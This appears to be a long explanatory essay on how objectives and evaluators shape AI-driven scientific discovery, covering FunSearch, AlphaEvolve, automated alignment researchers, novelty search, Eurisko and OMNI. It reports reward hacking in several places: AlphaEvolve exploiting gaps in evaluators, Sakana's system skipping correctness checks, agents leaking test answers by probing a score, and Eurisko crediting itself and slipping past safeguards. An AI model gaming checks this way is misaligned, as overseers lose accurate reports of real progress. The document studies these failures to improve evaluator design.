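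Bisht and colleagues propose that journals and funders reward researchers for reporting failed experiments, that researchers film and annotate laboratory procedures, and that AI systems register every hypothesis before testing it. Automated laboratories make some of this easy, because a robot can log a failure as readily as a success. Adam's records already linked more than 10,000 elements of its investigations in a form that computers can read. Such records would give later models some of the knowledge that papers omit, but only about experiments that robots can perform.

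## How much of the discovery lies in the objective that people write?

In nearly every discovery described so far, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success. A sceptic could conclude that those people made the discovery and that the model only completed a search somebody else had designed. Whether that is fair depends on what people supplied, which can include:

- the question
- the form that a candidate has to take
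- the evaluator
- the starting point, such as a program to improve
- hints during the search
- the decision that the result matters

People can settle a great deal in advance. When Batorski and Swoboda had a small model design formulas for making a language model forget specified data, they required every candidate to be a Python function of four inputs, which measured the probability of the text to forget and the text to keep under the current model and a reference model. Batorski and Swoboda also wrote the score, which gave equal weight to forgetting and to how useful the language model remained. The small model chose the formula and the length of training without help. It could find a better formula of this kind, but not a method that needed any other information.

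Other systems start with more material. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose users supply working code to improve, a list of relevant papers and a dataset.

The table shows who supplied what in four of the cases from earlier sections.

| | FunSearch on cap sets | Typical October 2026 proof | Riemann hypothesis | Cell-free protein production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Mathematicians | OpenAI, from existing open problems | Riemann, in 1859 | OpenAI and Ginkgo |
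| Form of a candidate | Researchers: a short function inside a fixed program | A proof, by convention | A proof, by convention | A mixture of ingredients |
| Evaluator | Researchers' code, which counts points | Readers and, for some proofs, Lean | Lean, with a statement that experts had vetted | Robots, measuring the yield |
| Starting point | A function that ranks all points equally | The prompt, usually unpublished | Alpöge's "toy setting" | An earlier best result to beat |
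| Hints during the search | A symmetry, for one of the results | None | Alpöge, throughout | Improvements to laboratory procedures |
| Decision that it matters | Mathematicians | OpenAI, then mathematicians | Mathematicians, long before | The two companies |

People supplied the question every time, but their part in the search ranged from nothing to constant guidance. For example, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge opens his note on the hypothesis by saying he believes he discovered the proof while working with Claude.

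A model sometimes answers a different question from the one it was asked. Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and got a better bound on the zeta zeros instead. Anthropic calls that result an unintended by-product of the request. Claude also offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it, so the model was the first to judge that the result was worth reporting.

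### How an objective carries information

Suppose the answer to a problem is one string of 20 zeros and ones. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such strings. An objective that accepts only one of them carries 20 bits of information, one for each digit. The searcher still has to extract that information from the evaluator, and how long this takes depends on what the evaluator returns.

If the evaluator returns only "right" or "wrong", the searcher can do no better than try the strings one by one. That takes about 524,000 tests on average, because each failure eliminates only one string. The first test provides about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

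Now suppose the evaluator reports how many digits are correct. The searcher can start with any string, change one digit at a time and keep each change that raises the score. If the score falls, the original digit was right. Each test after the first settles one digit, which is one bit, so 21 tests are always enough.

But whoever writes an evaluator that counts correct digits must already know the string, so a search with that evaluator only recovers an answer its author had. A yes-or-no test can often be written without knowing the answer. For example, anyone can check whether two numbers multiply to give a third without knowing the factors in advance.

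The most useful scores for discovery measure progress without requiring the people who write them to know the answer. FunSearch's evaluator counted the points in a cap set, which doesn't require knowing how large a cap set can get. An evaluator can also return information besides a score. ResearchEVO's evaluator gives the model error messages and partial outputs, so the model can repair a crashed program instead of guessing what went wrong.

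The choice of score can also determine what kind of answer the search produces. For Kakeya and Nikodym sets, Georgiev and colleagues wanted a rule that would work on grids of many sizes, so they tested each of AlphaEvolve's constructions on many large grids and averaged the results. A trick that worked for only one size scored poorly. They also found that AlphaEvolve wrote more general programs when they showed it the best earlier solutions for small cases only.

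### How a graded score can lead to a dead end

A graded score makes a search quick only if improving the score tends to bring the search closer to the answer. Suppose the evaluator scores a 20-digit string by counting its ones, except that the string of all zeros, which is the correct answer, scores 21.

A searcher who changes one digit at a time and keeps every improvement will turn zeros into ones until the string is all ones, with a score of 20. Changing any digit then lowers the score to 19, so the search stops. The answer, all zeros, scores 21, but reaching it from there means changing all 20 digits at once. Restarting from a random string hardly helps, because the first step towards the answer lowers the score unless the string has fewer than two ones, and only 21 of the million or so strings do. This search therefore almost never finds the answer, although blind guessing eventually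 would.

Real searches get stuck too. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs reached 512 points, though all of them had a graded score. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes drifted towards stable but trivial solutions, and that they had to design the evaluator cleverly to prevent this. FunSearch's separate populations and AgentDiscover's fresh sessions can help a search escape a dead end, but a better score can remove the dead end. Writing such a score requires some understanding of where good answers are likely to be.

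### Goodhart's law

A score can also reward something other than what its author wanted. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in the 1970s. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) applies Goodhart's law to mathematics. Solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits, such as new techniques, trained students and better textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress. Tao expects that pursuing one of these goals too hard will no longer advance the others as it used to. Trying to solve as many problems as possible produces many wrong proofs, and requiring that the proofs be verified may still produce correct proofs that nobody understands.

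Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, partly because models optimise for output that looks satisfactory and partly because companies have a financial interest in impressive numbers. The first reason is weaker when Lean checks the proofs, since a proof that only looks right will fail, but the second applies equally to formal proofs.

Luck alone can create a gap between the score and the goal. If 150 methods are equally good and random error moves each one's score up or down, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Reporting only that score would make one method look like an improvement when it is no better than the others.

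Exploiting the evaluator is worse, because the search can get better at it. Systems such as AlphaEvolve build on their highest-scoring candidates, so once one candidate scores well through a flaw in the test, later candidates exploit the same flaw. The share of invalid candidates that pass then rises, whereas the earlier calculation of false positives assumed it was fixed. In reinforcement learning, researchers call this reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a model settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

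Georgiev and colleagues reported a "cheating phenomenon" when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Some problems required a function that was positive everywhere, but a computer can't test every point, so the evaluator tested a finite number of them. AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited the gaps. For example, suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all of those points, even though it is negative everywhere between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes by cheap language models when the set-up relied on their answers. The researchers concluded that such experiments need carefully designed evaluators.

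In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, to make them faster. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. It wanted faster programs that gave the same results, so its evaluator timed each program and was supposed to compare its output with the correct one. Outside testers couldn't confirm the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the evaluator to skip the correctness check.

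Sakana AI's researchers later examined the problem in more detail by running an improved system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for this work (Lange, Sun et al., 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks, but 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed ones. Some programs appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster purely by exploiting loopholes.

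Many of these loopholes were in the tasks themselves. Some tasks compared the new program with needlessly slow code. Others had correct outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could be larger than the outputs themselves. If a test tolerates errors of up to 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a program that just returns zero will pass. KernelBench also tested each program on only one configuration of inputs, so a program could pass even if it failed on all others.

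Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions, and their system still found real improvements of up to 2.5 times. The search method could therefore make useful discoveries, but the original evaluator couldn't distinguish them from fake ones.

### When agents raise a research metric

Two studies from 2026 show more directly what happens when agents optimise a research metric and people then test the results elsewhere. In the first, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to teach it. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves.

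The metric was the "performance gap recovered", or

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and s is the accuracy it reaches with only the teacher's help. If w is 60 percent, c is 80 percent and s is 75 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of questions about which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

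In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people then applied the agents' two best methods to new tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. When the team tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one idea with one simple way of scoring, so this isn't strong evidence that the methods fail on large models. But it does show that a PGR of 0.97 on two small models doesn't reliably predict how useful a method will be elsewhere.

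The agents also raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The researchers wanted better ways to learn from a weak teacher, but the score measured only whether the final predictions were right. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs. The researchers detected these entries and disqualified them.

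Another exploit showed that a graded score that helps a legitimate search can also leak the answers. It used the same trick as the search for the 20-digit string. The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR. By changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose, an agent could learn the correct answer to that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such exploits only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

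Chen, Wen and Kirchner put much more work into the objective in the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each kind had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score at all. For example, if a method closes 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the test examples.

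This time, the top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The choice of objective seems to have determined whether the improvement was general or narrow.

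Exploits were rare but didn't disappear. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. Some agents also built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. The monitor may have missed subtler cases.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether hints help. They started one set of runs from 30 ideas collected from 28 experienced researchers and let the agents in another set choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. In the earlier study, by contrast, giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point had helped a lot, because without one the agents all settled on similar ideas. The later agents may have needed less help because they used a stronger model and began with a survey of the literature, but the two studies differ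 in too many ways to be sure.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best ideas on all seven behaviours the researchers had worked on. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods and people refine them.

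### Who deserves the credit?

When people write an objective and a model optimises it, the people don't necessarily deserve credit for the discovery. Mathematicians don't credit someone with a proof for stating the problem. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Fermat's statement specifies exactly what a proof has to establish, yet nobody credits him with Wiles's proof. Similarly, people admire Erdős for asking good questions, such as the unit distance conjecture, but they treat that as a different achievement from answering them.

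An objective can completely determine an answer without making it any easier to find. A defender of the argument could reply that an objective still contains more than a question does, because a computer can use it to find the answer. This is true in a strict sense, since a program that listed every possible proof and checked each one in Lean would eventually prove any provable statement. But it was just as true of Fermat's theorem during the 350 years when nobody could prove it.

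How much of the discovery lies in the objective depends on how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls this difference the generator-verifier gap and presents a set of problems chosen because the gap is large. Solving them requires a hard mathematical discovery, but a program can check a proposed solution. The person who writes the checker for such a problem therefore does very little of the work of discovery.

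The argument holds when writing the test was the hard part. In the extreme case, the evaluator that counts correct digits, the person who wrote the test already had the whole answer. More often, the person has a vague goal and has to find a score that captures it. Some experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. In the work on bad behaviour in language models, a single benchmark produced narrow fixes, while a well-chosen set of benchmarks produced general ones. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. If they are right, the people who design the evaluations will deserve more of the credit.

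One way to judge how much an objective contributed to a discovery is to look at what others achieved with the same objective. Mathematicians had been able to work on the unit distance conjecture since 1946 and had not disproved it, so the objective can't account for much of that discovery. By contrast, two mathematicians used ordinary optimisation methods to beat AlphaEvolve's first record for the flattest sum, so the language model wasn't essential there. Nobody has reported such a comparison for the cheaper protein mixtures, so the model's contribution to them is unknown.

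When people contributed a lot, they often did so by guiding the search rather than by writing the objective. Most of FunSearch's improvement to the bound on cap sets came after researchers noticed a symmetry in its first result and narrowed the search, without changing the objective. Alpöge chose the strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he didn't write the hypothesis, which was the objective. In both cases, people deserve credit as collaborators in the search.

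Authorship is a separate matter, because it also involves responsibility for mistakes. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. Tao supports the declaration and quotes its request that authors try to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. That request matters a great deal for proofs that combine existing ideas. For instance, the mathematicians whose papers Claude combined to get its bound on the zeta zeros contributed far more to the result than the person who typed the prompt.

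## Can a model choose its own questions and goals?

In the discoveries described so far, people supplied the question even when the model did all the searching. A model that chose its own questions would do more of the work. It might also find things that people miss when they aim at a goal, because aiming directly at a goal can lead a search away from it.

### Why a fixed objective can block discovery

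A score that measures closeness to a goal can point a search the wrong way. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this deception and illustrate it with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you have to push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress. The puzzle in which the score rewarded ones but the answer was all zeros was deceptive in this sense.

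*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps a search find the right direction. The score is also more likely to mislead the search, because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it.

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary search varied the networks. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. The other gave each robot a novelty score,

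novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where d₁ to d_k measure how far the robot finished from the k nearest places where other robots had finished. If k is 3 and the values are 1, 2 and 6, the score is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner scores low, and one that stops somewhere new scores high, even if it is farther from the goal. As a control, a third version selected robots at random.

| Runs that solved the maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random selection |
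|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without some outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

(For closeness to the goal in the hard maze, another passage in the paper gives 4 instead of 3.)

The hard maze has dead ends that stop just short of the goal. Robots that entered them scored well, and leaving would have lowered their scores. Novelty search soon explored the dead ends and went on to other parts of the maze. It also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance. Rewarding distance can favour a robot that falls forward as far as possible, which is a poor starting point for learning to walk.

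The last row of the table shows the main weakness of rewarding novelty alone. Once robots could leave the maze, they could keep finishing in new places outside it without learning anything about the inside. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 runs is small enough to be due to chance.

Novelty search also depends on people, because someone has to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared where robots finished, which suits a task that requires reaching a particular place. When they compared only the robots' distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

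A language model is much more like the robot in the open maze, because it can always write something new. A model that chooses its own goals therefore needs some way to pick out the new things worth pursuing.

### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, an early program of this kind, in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, but eventually stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new areas it reached. In Eurisko, heuristics could also change other heuristics.

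*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic for trying to generalise any rule that had often succeeded. The program Eurisko applied it to a rule that required several conditions at once, and made a version that required only one of them. The new version came up for consideration much more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and added a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

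Eurisko is best known for winning a 1981 tournament of the space war game Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains that players design a fleet on an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

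Lenat steered Eurisko a great deal. He directed it to work on games, entered the rules of Traveller and supplied a starting fleet. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He must have done this about a hundred times, since the work took 1,300 hours of machine time. He credited himself with 60 percent of the win and Eurisko with 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that Lenat won and Eurisko merely did his calculations, but admits to knowing nothing about the game. By Lenat's account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs.

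Eurisko also ran into a problem that any system with control over its own standards will face. One of its new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This early case of exploiting the evaluator was hard to stop because the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote. He finally put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't modify it, so the program could no longer revise everything about how it judged itself.

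Eurisko was less impressive in mathematics. After about 500 hours, it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat agreed. But it produced no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because so many great mathematicians had already explored those fields.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Lenat had to judge for himself which of Eurisko's ideas were worth keeping. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to make that kind of judgment. They reasoned that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned to tell the difference.

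The test used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where a separate program learned by practising tasks. There were 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 boring ones that repeated them, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible, so a program that chose tasks at random would waste 91 percent of its practice.

A standard way to choose tasks for a program is to pick those on which its success rate is changing. This avoids impossible tasks but not boring ones, because the program can make progress on collecting seven pieces of wood and then eight. OMNI therefore also asked GPT-3, now a very old model, which tasks were interesting, and made the others a thousand times less likely to be chosen.

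| How the program chose its practice | Tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By progress | 55 | 9 |
| By progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

A task counted as learned if the program succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. The total number of tasks learned also went up, presumably because skills from other tasks carried over to the boring ones, even though OMNI mostly skipped those.

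The model's judgements worked almost as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But the researchers had written that list. It is also far easier to see that eight pieces of wood are much like seven than to judge which open question in biology matters.

GPT-4 invented tasks for a program learning to act in a simulated kitchen. When the program could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife and wrote code to check whether the program had done it. The program learned more tasks this way than from randomly generated ones. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model writes the code for new practice environments. The system also compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to check whether it is new.

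### Looking for surprises

A model can also choose questions where the evidence would change its answer. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data and writes a program to test it. The system then measures how much the result changed the model's answers.

To do this, it asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. If the model says yes k times before and m times after, the system represents the two states of belief as

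before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and the average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one is from another:

surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

Here θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis, and the integral runs from 0 to 1.

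Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before seeing the result and 0 times out of 10 afterwards. Its belief goes from Beta(9, 3), with an average of 0.75, to Beta(9, 13), with an average of 0.41, and the surprise is about 3.2. If it instead answers yes all 10 times afterwards, the average rises to 0.86 and the surprise is about 0.6.

The system counts a result as a discovery only if the average reaches or crosses 0.5, so the 0.6 wouldn't count. After 8 initial yes answers, at least 8 of the 10 later answers would need to be no. A tree search then decides which line of inquiry to extend. It favours lines that have led to many such reversals but still tries neglected ones.

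Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each and GPT-4o, now an old model. It found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other ways of searching. They also compared Bayesian surprise with simply asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering then rated the findings:

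| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring changes in the model's answers predicted human surprise far better than asking the model directly. But the findings from this method were no more interesting or useful to people than those from the other methods.

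Surprising results are also more likely than others to be wrong. If a system tests 500 false hypotheses and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 25 will appear to be true. In most of AutoDiscovery's surprises, though, the model had predicted a pattern that the data didn't support. Some of those patterns may be real but too weak to show up in that dataset. The researchers found that nearly all the programs tested what they were meant to test, but this doesn't rule out false positives or missed patterns.

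AutoDiscovery chose its own questions, but every hypothesis had to concern the variables in a dataset that people supplied. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu and colleagues distinguish exploration, which tests uncertain ideas that a system can already express, from discovery, which extends what the system can express. By that standard, most of what AutoDiscovery does is exploration, although scientists who study existing data often do the same.

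A model may find new questions by noticing what its current answers leave unexplained. Another group, Yu and colleagues, built software for simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. The software records these gaps along with hypotheses, and the model uses the record to decide what to propose next. The overall goal of finding the hidden law stays the same.

### Writing rewards and practice problems

Two other systems let a model write goals that serve a larger purpose. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. A reward function is a formula that scores how well a robot is doing at each moment of its training. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and wrote several reward functions, and the system trained a robot on each. GPT-4 then used the results to write better ones. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 percent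 of 29 tasks.

People still chose the task, such as spinning a pen in a robotic hand, and the measure of success, but GPT-4 chose the intermediate goals. These goals help because a beginner learns almost nothing from a reward for success alone. This also partly answers Lehman and Stanley, since a model can replace a deceptive score with a better one if it can identify why robots are getting stuck.

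In Absolute Zero (2025), a model writes its own practice problems. Each is a small programming puzzle, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output, and a computer checks the answer by running the program. The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for writing good ones. If the model solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the reward for writing that puzzle is 1 − s, or zero if the model never solves it. For example, the model earns 0.875 for writing a puzzle it solves once in eight attempts, and nothing for writing one it always solves.

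Small models trained on problems they set themselves did better on average at maths and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, the researchers chose the kinds of puzzle and the formula that defines a good one. The formula rewards difficulty rather than importance, so it helps a model improve but doesn't help it decide what to work on.

### Working out a goal that someone else has set

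ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by exploring what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. When the test came out, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

Mowshowitz reported that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so a good part of its performance depended on the software around it.

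The scores show that models can now work out an unstated goal by trial and error, which almost none could do eight months earlier. This skill is useful in research, where the original question often turns out to be badly posed. But each game's designers chose its goal, and the player can confirm a guess by winning. A scientist choosing a research question can't confirm the choice this way, because nobody has decided in advance which question is right.

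### Are models' research ideas any good?

The best-known test of models' research ideas is a 2024 study by Si and colleagues at Stanford University. More than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, as more novel than the experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

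In 2025 the same group had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, which erased the model's lead. The human ideas now scored higher on many measures, so an idea's novelty on paper was a poor guide to its value.

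Some of the ideas that seemed new were also unoriginal. In 2025, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents that models had written. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents paraphrased the method of an existing paper, or borrowed heavily from one, without credit. Reviewers who aren't looking for the source can easily mistake such an idea for a new one.

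In *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out its own research ideas. It generated many ideas by combining pairs of recent papers about AI agents with examples of working code. A person picked 50 and added short comments, and the system tried each idea five times. It reported 19 discoveries. After outside reviewers had read the system's papers and the researchers had checked the code and tried to replicate the results, 6 of the 19 appeared sound and at least slightly new.

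The 250 attempts cost an average of $4.23 each, or about $176 per surviving discovery, not counting the time of the people who chose and checked them. Without the human comments, the number of acceptable discoveries fell by about a third.

Newer models do better, at least at choosing how to pursue a goal that people have set. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents did about as well without researchers' ideas as with them. The Stanford results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because nobody has yet repeated the full experiment with those models, including carrying out the ideas.

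### Do models all want to study the same things?

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI pushes science towards problems that are easy to measure. A model can design battery materials with whatever property a chemist asks for, but the chemist has to decide whether conductivity, durability or ease of manufacture is limiting batteries. Conductivity is easy to score, so it may get more attention than it deserves.

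Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but that the spread of AI reduced the range of topics in science by 4.6 percent. People mostly chose those topics, so the study is better evidence about how scientists use AI than about what a model would choose. A model trained on the resulting papers could still learn a bias toward the same narrower range of topics.

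Their other concern is that models think too much alike. They gave 12 leading models from four companies 102 papers on materials science and biology, and asked each model for new hypotheses that would extend the work. They then used a measure of variety that counts near-duplicates as less than one hypothesis each:

| Source of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked ten times | 2.9 distinct ideas | 2.6 distinct ideas |
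| Ten different models | 3.6 distinct ideas | 3.1 distinct ideas |

Asking ten models instead of one added less than one distinct idea. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because it favours familiar answers, but their experiment didn't test this. The experiment also didn't include scientists, who might have ideas similar to one another's after reading the same paper.

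This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get variety by using many models. Giving each agent a different starting point may reduce the problem, as it did in Anthropic's work on weak-to-strong supervision. A search can also directly reward departures from consensus, as AutoDiscovery does.

In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have dismissed it. A system that looks for surprises would have marked it as important, but it would also have marked false readings from a faulty instrument. Many experts dismissed the pattern for years, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

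### Does a goal count as a model's own if it comes from training?

On one view, a model can never set its own goals, because every goal derives from a human one. Even a model that picks an unusual question has learned from people what a good question looks like. OMNI relies on human writing to judge what is interesting, and researchers chose the formula that AutoDiscovery uses to look for surprises. If a model wrote a better formula, it would still be applying standards it had learned from people.

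This argument applies equally to people. Nobody chooses their first goals. Evolution gave us hunger and curiosity, and parents and teachers taught us what to admire. A doctoral student usually learns which problems matter from a supervisor, and may get a first topic that way too. If the student later asks a question the supervisor never considered, we call it the student's question, although the taste behind it came largely from others. If a person's goal can be their own despite these influences, then the fact that a model got a goal from people through training isn't enough to show that the goal is not its own.

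People and models still develop their goals differently. A scientist's taste changes over decades of failed experiments and arguments with colleagues, and those changes last. Most of the systems described here use the same model throughout and carry experience forward only in an archive or notes. Absolute Zero is an exception because training changes the model that writes the problems, but the formula that defines a good problem stays fixed.

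Scientists also have different backgrounds, so they disagree about what is worth studying, and a field can pursue several hunches at once. Copies of one model have the same training, and the experiment by Bisht and colleagues suggests that even models from different companies have similar preferences.

People can also abandon a goal altogether, as when a biologist loses faith in a project and moves to another field or decides that the question was a mistake. None of the systems in this section had that much freedom. Lenat applied Eurisko to games, Agarwal and colleagues chose the 21 datasets, and Jansen and colleagues supplied the papers CodeScientist drew on. The experiments therefore show that models can choose questions within a subject, but hardly test whether a model could choose the subject.

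## Does finding a correct answer amount to understanding it?

A search can end with a correct answer that nobody can explain. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. Proof checkers accepted it within a day of its release in November 2026, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." People disagree about whether such a result is already knowledge or only the raw material for it.

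### Deutsch's view of knowledge

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch holds that real knowledge is explanatory. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but can't explain anything. Given the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but engineers would still need theories to work out why and what to change.

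In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. You could swap in other gods and griefs, and the story would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and if you change any part of this explanation, it stops working. It also implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter.

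His view rests on three premises:

1. The most valuable knowledge consists of explanations, not just correct answers or predictions.
2. People guess explanations and do not derive them from data. Here Deutsch follows Popper.
3. Guesses become knowledge through criticism, which weeds out explanations that are wrong or easy to vary.

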